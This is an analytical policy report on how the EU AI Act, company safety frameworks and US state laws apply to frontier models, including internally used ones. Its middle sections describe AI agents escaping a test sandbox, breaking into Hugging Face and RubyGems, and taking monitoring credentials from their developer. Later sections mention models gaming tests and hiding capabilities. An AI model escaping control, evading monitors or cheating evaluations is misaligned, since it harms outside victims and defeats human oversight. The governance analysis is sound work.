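On this internal-use reading, Article 2(8) exempts only work done before any deployment, so the exemption ends once staff start using a system for their jobs, even if it is never released to the public. Eliška Andrš (2026) likewise warns in the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope".

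The third step is the weakest because it relies on a recital to give "placed on the market" a meaning that few readers would find in the article itself. The same recital also exempts purely internal processes, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. For ordinary models, that exemption defeats the argument in many cases. For systemic-risk models, the fourth point of recital 97 may save the argument. It says these models should "always" be subject to the "relevant" obligations, which would be odd wording if the obligations lapsed whenever a company kept a model in-house. But a company's lawyers could answer that the "relevant" obligations are only those that already apply, which leaves the question open.

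The second step also requires use "in the Union", so a model used only by staff in San Francisco may not meet it. Pistillo concedes that nobody yet knows how courts will interpret the phrase. The Act does cover foreign providers when people in the EU use a system's output, for instance when an AI agent in the United States produces research results that the company shares with its EU office. But this rule, too, concerns systems, so a regulator would again need recital 97 to connect it to the model.

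A simpler way to cover internal use would be to read "placing on the market" broadly. The definition refers to supplying a model for use "in the course of a commercial activity", and EU deforestation rules, for example, use similar words for a company's use of goods in its own business. Pistillo points out that the Commission's guidelines list a model "used for internal processes" among their examples of placing on the market. The fuller wording in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's guide, is narrower because the processes must be essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or must affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission therefore counts some internal use as placing on the market, but its example does not support counting all of it. Pistillo also doubts the broad reading because it would erase most of the difference between placing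 on the market and putting into service.

### Three models under both readings

The disagreement is easier to judge on particular cases. In each of the following, the model is general-purpose and above the systemic-risk threshold.

| Model | Release reading | Internal-use reading |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use it only to write the developer's code | No duties, unless the code is essential to a product | Duties from first use, if that use is in the EU |
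| The developer never releases it | No duties | Duties only if staff use it for more than tests and scientific research |
| It will succeed a model already on sale | No duties until release, unless it counts as the same model | Duties from first internal use, or earlier if it counts as the same model |

The release reading gives the simplest answer for a model that only writes code, but the Commission's example complicates it. If the model writes the software behind the developer's commercial chatbot, its work might be essential for providing a product. The developer could reply that human programmers would write the software if the model were unavailable. That reply gets weaker as the model writes more of the code, though the guidelines don't specify when it fails. The developer can't rely on Article 2(6), because writing product code is not scientific research.

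A developer that trains a model, tests it and abandons it has no duties under either reading of the Act. Apollo Research's summary of Pistillo's memorandum lists pre-training and later training among the activities that the Act leaves out. The Commission, by contrast, treats the model's lifecycle as beginning at pre-training. Even the lawyers who want the Act to cover internal use would therefore start the duties later than the Commission does.

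If staff instead use the model internally as a research assistant, the argument that duties begin at internal use depends on what "scientific research" means in Article 2(6). Recital 25 distinguishes it from "product-oriented" research, which the Act exempts only until the resulting system enters service. Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which also treats the two differently. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and product-oriented research as work on developing a product or further developing a substance.

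By analogy, an AI model would be scientific if a developer built it for small, contained experiments with no direct link to its products. For example, researchers might deliberately train a model to have a flaw so that they can study the flaw safely. A model that makes the chips used for training run more efficiently would be product-oriented.

The analogy is only partly convincing. Some scientific research is enormous, such as the work at CERN's particle accelerators, and the EU's data protection law defines scientific research broadly, including privately funded research and technological development. Purpose doesn't clearly separate science from commercial development either. An AI system might discover a new learning method in a purely scientific project, and its developer might build the next commercial model on that method a year later. The boundary between the two matters because AI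 research is one of the most consequential internal uses of a model.

A developer's duties for an unreleased successor to a released model depend on how it made the successor. The Commission regards further work on an existing model as part of the same model's life. If the successor is the released model after another round of reinforcement learning, the Commission considers it already on the market, and the developer owes the full duties for it even before customers can use it. If the developer started again with a new pre-training run, the successor is a new model, and the developer's duties for it begin at launch under the reading that ties duties to release.

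Two successors with the same abilities could thus have different legal positions. The Commission accepts that techniques such as distillation and merging weights make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins, and a regulator could find out only by examining training records. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing enforcement can simply say it has shut down one model and is using a different one.

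### The Hugging Face incident

These questions arose in practice in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. To see how far the models could go, it had disabled the safeguards used in its commercial products, and it relied on a sandbox, an isolated software environment, to contain them. The models escaped and eventually broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

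OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August. The dates below come from that day's technical report, as relayed in Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Avcioglu's *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (2026).

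| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Models have reached the open internet by this date, and an internal team notices |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| 11–13 July | Agents operate inside Hugging Face's systems |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident publicly |
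| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Much of this took 13 hours. They also attacked OpenAI. Constantin reports that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

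Several models took part, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. But an internal-only research model had the "broadest confirmed role in the incident", according to the technical report quoted by Andrš. Metz and Stone report that OpenAI had trained this model to be more persistent than many others and to work more closely with other agents. The company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. At least part of the cause therefore arose during training, months before a duty that starts at release could have had any effect.

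If duties begin at release, OpenAI had no AI Act duties for the research model, because it was testing the model and had not placed it on the market. If they begin at internal use, its duties depend on whether staff were already using the model for their work. If they were, the evaluation came after deployment and Article 2(8) no longer applied. If the evaluation was the model's only use, Pistillo's argument does not cover it either.

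Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the research model and a released model count as one model if OpenAI built both from the same pre-training run. OpenAI described the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that does not establish whether they share a pre-training run. GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to bring under the Act, because tests on a model already on the EU market are not pre-market tests. The Act might therefore cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the break-in, but not the research model, which carried out most of it.

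Read literally, the exception for real-world testing does not cover this incident, even though the agents were plainly acting on real systems. The definition describes a trial that a company chooses to run outside the laboratory, with a system doing the job it is meant for, whereas OpenAI meant its test to stay in a sandbox. The literal reading therefore places more duties on a company that plans a careful trial than on one that loses control of an experiment. A court could instead read the exception by its purpose and hold that the exclusion ends wherever a test affects outsiders.

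Victims may have other legal remedies, since Article 2(8) leaves the rest of EU law in place. But Gori notes that the EU's Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. This leaves open whether a developer need only have wanted no harm, or whether a court should examine what it did to prevent it.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies in a similar test. According to Soares, the model believed those systems were within the scope of the exercise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed such incidents within about two months, so it is hard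 to treat escapes during testing as one company's lapse. The Anthropic and Google incidents appear to have been much smaller than the Hugging Face break-in, though the published accounts give much less detail about them.

### What the Commission has said

The Commission has made two statements that are hard to reconcile. It told Soares that the provider of an advanced model must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". It has also said that the rules apply to a model being tested only once the model escapes and affects the EU market.

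The difference is large in the Hugging Face case. If the duties cover the whole lifecycle, OpenAI had to address the risk of escape from the start of training, and certainly once its team saw the models online in late May. If the duties begin only with an escape that affects the EU market, the Act began to apply on 11 July at the earliest, 46 days after the models had reached the internet and two weeks after staff let the evaluation continue. OpenAI did not detect the intrusion until 19 July, after the agents had finished, so neither the company nor the Commission would have known before then that the duties had begun.

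The statements can be reconciled if the Commission means that full lifecycle duties apply to models intended for the market, while other models come under the Act only when they cause problems outside the developer. This would be close to the reading that duties begin at release, with an exception for accidents. The Commission could investigate after a model escaped, but the developer would have had no duty under the Act to prevent the escape.

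The Commission has acted as if it has jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed it before their incidents became public, and it has acknowledged that OpenAI should have reported an earlier escape in May that involved RubyGems, a software platform. It has also sent providers formal information requests, partly about how they secure their models. By mid-October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The article also raised the question of whether the Act covers rogue models that escape from testing.

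A Commission spokesperson said in September that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, agreed that the legal powers exist and asked for more staff and political backing for the AI Office. But Benifei told Soares that the power to restrict or recall applies to dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which is the condition in dispute.

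### Drafting that would close the gap

More guidance from the Commission can't settle the matter, because guidelines cannot extend a law beyond its text. The Code of Practice covers part of the gap, since its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to assess systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release. But as Pistillo points out, which duties apply to a covered model before its release is a separate question from whether the Act covers a model that stays inside the company. A court might eventually answer the second question, but only if the Commission brings a case and the company fights it.

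The smallest amendment would add "or putting into service" to the part of Article 2 that deals with models. This would write the internal-use reading into the law. California's SB 53 already covers internal use explicitly. But the amendment would still require use in the EU, and it would not cover training or any testing before staff start using the model. If OpenAI's research model was used only for the evaluation, this amendment would not have covered it.

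Writing the Commission's escape test into the Act would also be easy, and it would clarify the duty to report and investigate after an accident. But everything a developer should do to prevent the accident comes before the test applies.

A rule that covered the Hugging Face case from the beginning would have to start at pre-training. It could apply only to models with systemic risk, and only to companies that already have a general-purpose model on the EU market. A new article might read:

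> A provider that has placed a general-purpose AI model on the Union market shall comply with Articles 52 and 55 for every general-purpose AI model with systemic risk that it develops. These obligations apply from the start of each model's large pre-training run, whether or not the provider places that model on the market. The exclusions in Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 3(63) do not apply to these obligations.

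Under the first sentence, the duties would no longer depend on the developer's plans. A company would gain nothing by delaying a release decision or calling its model a research project, and it would no longer matter much whether a successor came from a new pre-training run. Requiring that the company already have a model on the market also gives the EU a reason to regulate training elsewhere, because the company has chosen to do business in Europe. The second sentence is necessary because the exclusions would otherwise cancel the first. An article would then support Recital 97's statement that systemic-risk models are always subject to the relevant duties.

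The rule's most serious drawback is that it would regulate dangerous-capability tests, which a regulator wants developers to run. OpenAI switched off its models' safeguards to learn what they could do, and a developer that feared a penalty for every test might learn less. The duties during training and testing should therefore cover containment, monitoring and reporting escapes, while the fuller assessment could wait until the developer is about to give the model to its staff or customers. The Commission's guidelines already allow for this, since they call for measures proportionate to the risk and more thorough ones before key decisions.

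Removing the exemption for scientific research would worry universities, although few train models above 10^25 FLOP or have one on the market. A large public research project might be an exception, and lawmakers could give it lighter duties if it kept the model contained.

The clause would still miss a company with no general-purpose model on the EU market. Such a company could train a frontier model in another country, use it only there and have no duties under EU law until the model was released or did harm in Europe. Removing the market condition would extend the law to these companies' training runs, but the Commission would have few practical means of inspecting or punishing the companies.

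## Writing the rule that says when to stop

Article 55 of the AI Act gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties. It must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and mitigate the large-scale risks that could come from developing, releasing or using the model. It must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against theft and attack.

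None of these duties sets a level of danger at which development has to stop. Suppose a provider finds that its half-trained model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Article 55 requires the provider to mitigate that risk, but it does not specify how much mitigation is enough or what happens if no safeguard works. The Commission could argue that the provider has to stop training if it has no other way to reduce the risk. The provider could reply that it was still working on safeguards, and the article would not settle the dispute.

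The Code of Practice is more specific about when a provider may go ahead. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, who led the drafting, warn in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. So the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken Article 55.

### How a signatory decides

A signatory first writes a framework that describes how it will judge and reduce risks. During development, it runs quick tests at trigger points it chooses itself, such as each time training compute passes a certain amount. It must also carry out a full assessment at least once before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the relevant part of the Code, sets out the steps of this assessment.

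The signatory first identifies the risks. It has some freedom in choosing them, but the Code requires it to include four: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how the harm might come about.

It then analyses each risk. It gathers information from outside the model, such as incident databases and forecasts, and tests the model itself, partly with open-ended exploration to find unexpected abilities. From this it estimates how probable and how severe the harm is. The estimate can be a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros, or a single word such as "moderate".

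Measure 4.1 of the Code covers the standard against which the signatory compares these estimates. For each of the four compulsory risks, the signatory must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For other risks, the signatory can use different criteria if tiers would not suit them. The framework assigns safeguards to each tier, and the signatory must explain why the risk is acceptable once those safeguards are in place, so reaching a tier does not automatically mean stopping.

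The signatory must also leave a safety margin between its measurements and the threshold. The margin allows for the model improving after the test, testers failing to draw out everything it can do (under-elicitation), and users getting around safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but doesn't specify its size.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they are unacceptable, or foreseeably soon will be, it must make them acceptable before proceeding. It might withhold the model from the market, restrict or withdraw it, or add safeguards, and then repeat the whole assessment. Because the measure covers development, it could in principle stop a training run, but the listed remedies mostly concern the market and do not include pausing training.

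The signatory itself defines the tiers, sets the margin, and decides whether the result is acceptable. It must state in its framework whether governments or other outsiders have any influence on that decision, but it can comply by stating that they have none. The AI Office sees the unredacted framework and later receives the reasoning in a Model Report, but the signatory does not need the office's agreement before going ahead.

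The Code limits this freedom by requiring the signatory to justify its tiers, keep its framework at least up to the state of the art, and read the Code in light of its purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. A company that set its biological-weapons tier at "can build a pathogen unaided in an afternoon" would plainly be in breach. Breaches are harder to judge when several different thresholds are defensible.

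### A model just below the line

A hypothetical developer measures biological-weapons capability with a test marked out of 100. The next tier in its framework starts at 60 and requires much stronger protection against theft of the weights and strict limits on which staff can use the model. The developer has neither in place. Partway through training, the model scores 56 and has been gaining about one point a week.

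Some of the staff want a margin of nine points. Five points are for the extra performance that outside specialists got when they retested an earlier model after the company's testers. The other four are for the gain the model should make before the next test, which is four weeks away. This margin would lower the effective line to 51, which the model has already passed, so training would have to stop until the safeguards are ready.

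Other staff propose a margin of three points. They use the average shortfall in past tests, which was two points, and offer to test every week, so that the model can gain only one point between tests. The effective line is then 57, and training continues.

The developer could defend either margin in its framework. At one point a week, the wide margin would have halted the run five weeks ago, while the narrow one will halt it next week, a difference of six weeks of training. If the run has only a few days left, it will finish before the narrow margin can halt it.

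The Code's wording about risks that will foreseeably soon become unacceptable might help, because a model at 56 with two months of training left will probably reach 60. But the Code does not define "soon", and the developer decides what it foresees. The developer can also move the tier. If it concludes that the test exaggerates the danger, it can raise the line to 65, record the change and its reasons, and send the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. That conclusion might be correct, but a company four points away from an expensive halt is badly placed to judge it.

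### Company frameworks under pressure

Anthropic and OpenAI had rules of this kind before any law required them, and both have since changed the rules considerably.

Anthropic's first policy dates from September 2023. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic pledged in the earlier policy to stop training any model that crossed a set line until it was sure the model was safe. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that pledge.

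The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and does not commit Anthropic to following the industry recommendations on its own.

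The policy has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI in positions where sabotage could do lasting damage, and one concerns AI that automates research. The last is the most numerical. A model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the speed of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

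This threshold is more precise than the biological one, which a model crosses if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training. But it is still hard to measure, because somebody has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, and how much of the acceleration comes from automation rather than extra staff or chips.

The policy's critics and defenders agree that it gave up hard commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, says the policy replaced them with "reasonable-to-us arguments", but credits Anthropic with admitting this openly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards and promised to match a competitor's if they were more effective and cost about the same. GovAI's first reaction was nevertheless "rather negative".

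OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two main capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously promised not to release any model above "medium risk". The new version allows it to consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival has already released a similar one.

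OpenAI's clause about rivals says it may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. Anthropic's promises to move from its own plan toward the stricter industry recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Each clause is reasonable for a single company, but together they mean that one careless developer can lead OpenAI to loosen its rules and keep Anthropic from adopting stricter ones. A law that applied to all developers at once would remove this reason for weaker rules. Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators' involvement.

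A more direct test came in August 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was about to release, might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It changed several safety practices and announced that it was rewriting the framework that contained the threshold. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, and the Hugging Face break-in had given OpenAI good reason to do that. But OpenAI was also free to loosen them, just when the old rule would have begun to constrain it.

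Companies now also keep separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, in response to California's SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers released models, but internal use only in some cases. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's legal definitions in separate compliance documents. A widely reported promise may therefore not be in the document that a court would enforce.

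### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each made the company framework a legal requirement. The laws have almost the same core. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

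SB 53, as archived in AGORA's collection of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters. These include how it defines capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it reviews its safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The act does not set any threshold or specify what a developer must do on reaching one.

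The final version of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and copies most of this. The Illinois governor signed a similar act on 6 July 2026, the first in any state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois details below come from the engrossed bill, an earlier version of the signed act (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

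| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
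| File a statement before developing or releasing a model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Forbid a model because it is dangerous | No | No | No |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three laws forbid a developer to break its own framework, or to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models without safeguards. One had promised in its framework never to do this, so the attorney general can seek a penalty. The other kept to its framework, because it had promised only to weigh the benefits against the risks and can show that it did. The laws penalise the company that made the firmer promise, so a cautious lawyer would advise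 writing a vaguer one.

A developer can also change its promise. SB 53 requires it to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but does not expressly require it to publish the change before relying on it. A developer could loosen a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change and its justification four weeks later. California's attorney general could argue that the old published version still applied when the model was released, but the act's text does not settle this.

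The definition of catastrophic risk is stricter in one respect. It excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the act's term for a broadly trained general model. A developer therefore cannot discount a danger just because a rival's chatbot offers the same help. But the act does not prevent a developer from putting a clause about rivals into its framework and then complying with it.

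The penalties are small for the companies concerned. The heavier duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, and only 0.002% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. Fines can add up over several violations, and a finding that a company lied about catastrophic risk might damage its reputation more than the fine damages its finances.

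The New York and Illinois filing rules are weaker than they look. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contact details, and nothing about what the model can do. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

New York came close to enacting a prohibition. An earlier print of the New York State Senate's bill barred large developers from releasing or using any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order as well as a fine. The prohibition was still in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE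 Act Comparison Chart* (2025).

Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. They also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, contained a similar ban, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

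### Whether the law can set the line itself

The obvious objection to all of these rules is that a company isn't bound by criteria it sets for itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 framework, makes a narrower version of this objection. It praises the framework for addressing misalignment during internal use, but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards don't state how sure the company has to be that the safeguards work.

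METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a sample framework based mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on SB 53. METR states that it does not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels" and warns that the sample might not fully comply with either text. The sample therefore does not prove that a company could satisfy the law with an inadequate plan, but it suggests that addressing the topics in these texts is much easier than controlling the risk.

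A published threshold gives employees, journalists and regulators something specific to hold a company to, and the company can't change it without doing so visibly. The state laws add a fine for ignoring it, and signatories to the Code also have to justify their thresholds to the AI Office. These pressures work best on a company that wants to be consistent and has already written a precise threshold, and have much less effect if the threshold is vague.

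Defenders of self-set criteria reply that a number written into law would probably be wrong or soon become so. Anthropic admits in its policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. If a leading developer can't specify this for its own models, a legislature is unlikely to do better. Only a year after the AI Act became law, the chairs of the Code wrote in a statement published with it that the Act's compute threshold of 10^25 operations might soon fail to single out the most advanced models.

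Choosing the number is also difficult in principle. A test score is measurable, but it may mean little, because nobody knows how many more people could make a weapon with a model scoring 60 than with one scoring 50. The public cares instead about the probability of catastrophe. The state laws already specify how large the harm must be, and a legislature could add a limit on its probability, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per model per year. With 20 covered models at that limit, we would expect one catastrophe every 500 years. At 1 in 100, we would expect one every five years, but no current method could reliably determine which of the two limits a given model meets.

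These are good reasons not to write a test score into a statute, but they aren't reasons to let the developer choose the score. A statute could leave the numbers to a regulator, which would publish tiers for the four compulsory risks, revise them as tests improve, and require every covered developer to use them. The Code's chairs recommend something similar for the Code as a whole, with regular reviews, perhaps every two years, and emergency updates in rare cases. Updating capability tiers every two years would be too slow, given that Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

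A common line set by a regulator would sometimes be wrong too, and the mistake would then apply to every company at once. If the line were too strict, it would delay safe models for no reason. A regulator can limit this problem by letting a developer show that the test misjudges its model, as the Act already does for the compute threshold, though the developer would have to persuade someone other than itself. Developers could also cite a line that was too lax as proof that they had done enough, which a regulator can limit by treating its tiers as a minimum and still requiring developers to look for other dangers.

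### What would make the rule bite

A rule that can stop a model against its developer's wishes needs a measurable trigger, someone outside the company to decide whether the model has reached it, and a default of not proceeding while the answer is unclear. Versions of all three exist, but in different laws.

The Code comes closest to supplying the trigger because it requires measurable tiers, although each signatory sets its own. The prohibition that New York dropped shows why measurement matters. A court would have been an outside judge, but it would have had to decide what counted as an "unreasonable" risk, probably after the release and with experts on both sides. A developer could not have known in advance whether its model was legal. A published tier would have answered much of Hochul's complaint about specificity while keeping the ban.

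The Illinois act provides for an outside auditor, who cannot have a financial interest in the developer or a fee that depends on the result. But the audit covers compliance with the act, which on thresholds requires only that the developer have a framework and follow it. An auditor could report full compliance by a company whose biological-weapons tier was far too high. Having the auditor judge whether the tier was adequate would take only a short addition to the act, but much more expertise. In its policy, Anthropic favours going further, with third parties deciding which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are good enough. Anthropic would have to submit to these bodies itself, but it also sees them as a way to hold its rivals to the same standard.

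The default determines who bears the burden of uncertainty. Suppose different testers score a model anywhere from 50 to 64 on the invented biology test, where the tier is 60. If the developer may proceed unless somebody shows that the model is over the line, it continues. If it may proceed only after showing that the model is under the line, it stops or installs the safeguards as though the model had crossed. Several developers voluntarily took the second approach in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The Code's wording supports the same default, because a signatory may proceed only once it has judged the risks acceptable. New York's filing rule has an even clearer default, since a developer without a current statement may not operate a model, but its purpose is to maintain the state's contact list.

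Combining the three would change more than any of them would separately. A company's preferred margin would no longer decide whether training continued, and a clause about rivals would have no effect because the same line would apply to them. Most work could still continue. Developers whose models were well below a tier would notice little, and those near one could avoid a halt by preparing the safeguards early. The rule would be expensive for a developer that reached a tier unprepared, which is the case it exists for. It would also depend heavily on the outside judge, who could do little with only the developer's own test results.

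## Getting evidence that regulators can rely on

A stopping rule works only if someone can find out what a model can do. The developer is best placed to do this because it controls the model and knows how it was trained, but it also loses the most money if the tests find dangerous capabilities. Regulators therefore need ways to check the developer's tests and to learn about problems the tests missed. In the EU, most of the detailed rules on both are in the Code of Practice.

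### What the Code requires of tests

A model trained to refuse questions about nerve agents can score zero on a test of such questions, even if it is able to answer them. Anyone who gets around the refusals can still get the answers. Testers therefore try to draw out everything a model can do, a process the Code calls elicitation. They might give the model more computing power, better tools or tailored prompts, or train it further on similar tasks.

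The Code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, sets two minimum standards for elicitation. Testers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model, and they must test the model with the kind of tools it will have in use. If a company plans to sell a model as a coding agent, for example, testing it in a chat window is not enough. The test team needs access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. The team also needs enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most tests.

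Under Appendix 3.5, qualified outside evaluators must also test the model unless one of two exceptions applies. One covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the signatory must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. Any model released before the Code was published in 2025 can serve as a reference if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, even if no outsider ever tested it. This exception should rarely cover a company's most capable new model, because that model will normally score higher than the reference on the benchmarks.

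The other exception applies when a signatory searches for a qualified evaluator and fails to find one. The search must start early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If nobody suitable responds, the signatory may go ahead without an evaluator, but it must count the missing test as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The signatory decides how much uncertainty to add, so the missing test could have very little effect on its risk assessment.

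An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the signatory financially or operationally and reaches its own conclusions. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days.

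### The Model Report

The signatory sends its evidence to the AI Office in a Model Report. In it, the signatory must explain in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer true. The report must also include the test results, the methods behind them, any available reports from outside evaluators and a forecast of how the model will develop over the next six months. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

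The signatory must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that the office can judge the results for itself. If a model cheated in 10% of its test runs, there would be about a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five samples came from those runs. The office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It can ask for more samples. The signatory must also hand over any run that materially affects the understanding of a risk, but only if the signatory has noticed that run.

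The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, so the office may receive it on release day. A signatory can also delay the full report by up to 15 business days (three weeks) if the office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. It must then immediately send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any information that changes the general picture of systemic risk. The interim report need not include the test results, so the office could have the company's conclusion for three weeks without the data behind it. This matters most for an open-weight model, because thousands of people could download it before the office sees any test results.

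Signatories must update the report when something materially undermines their reasoning, such as further training or a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must normally update it at least every six months.

### Reporting incidents

The Code sets deadlines for the serious incident reports that Article 55 requires, counted from the day the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved.

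| Type of harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A signatory must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

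OpenAI's RubyGems incident was an early test of these rules. RubyGems distributes code packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 May 2026, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to it, according to Bueno Rebolledo, Thomas and Dey in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*. The agents also ran their own code on the servers of a related documentation site and tried to steal users' credentials, though it is unclear whether they got any. RubyGems had to suspend new registrations for four days and remove more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times in *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*.

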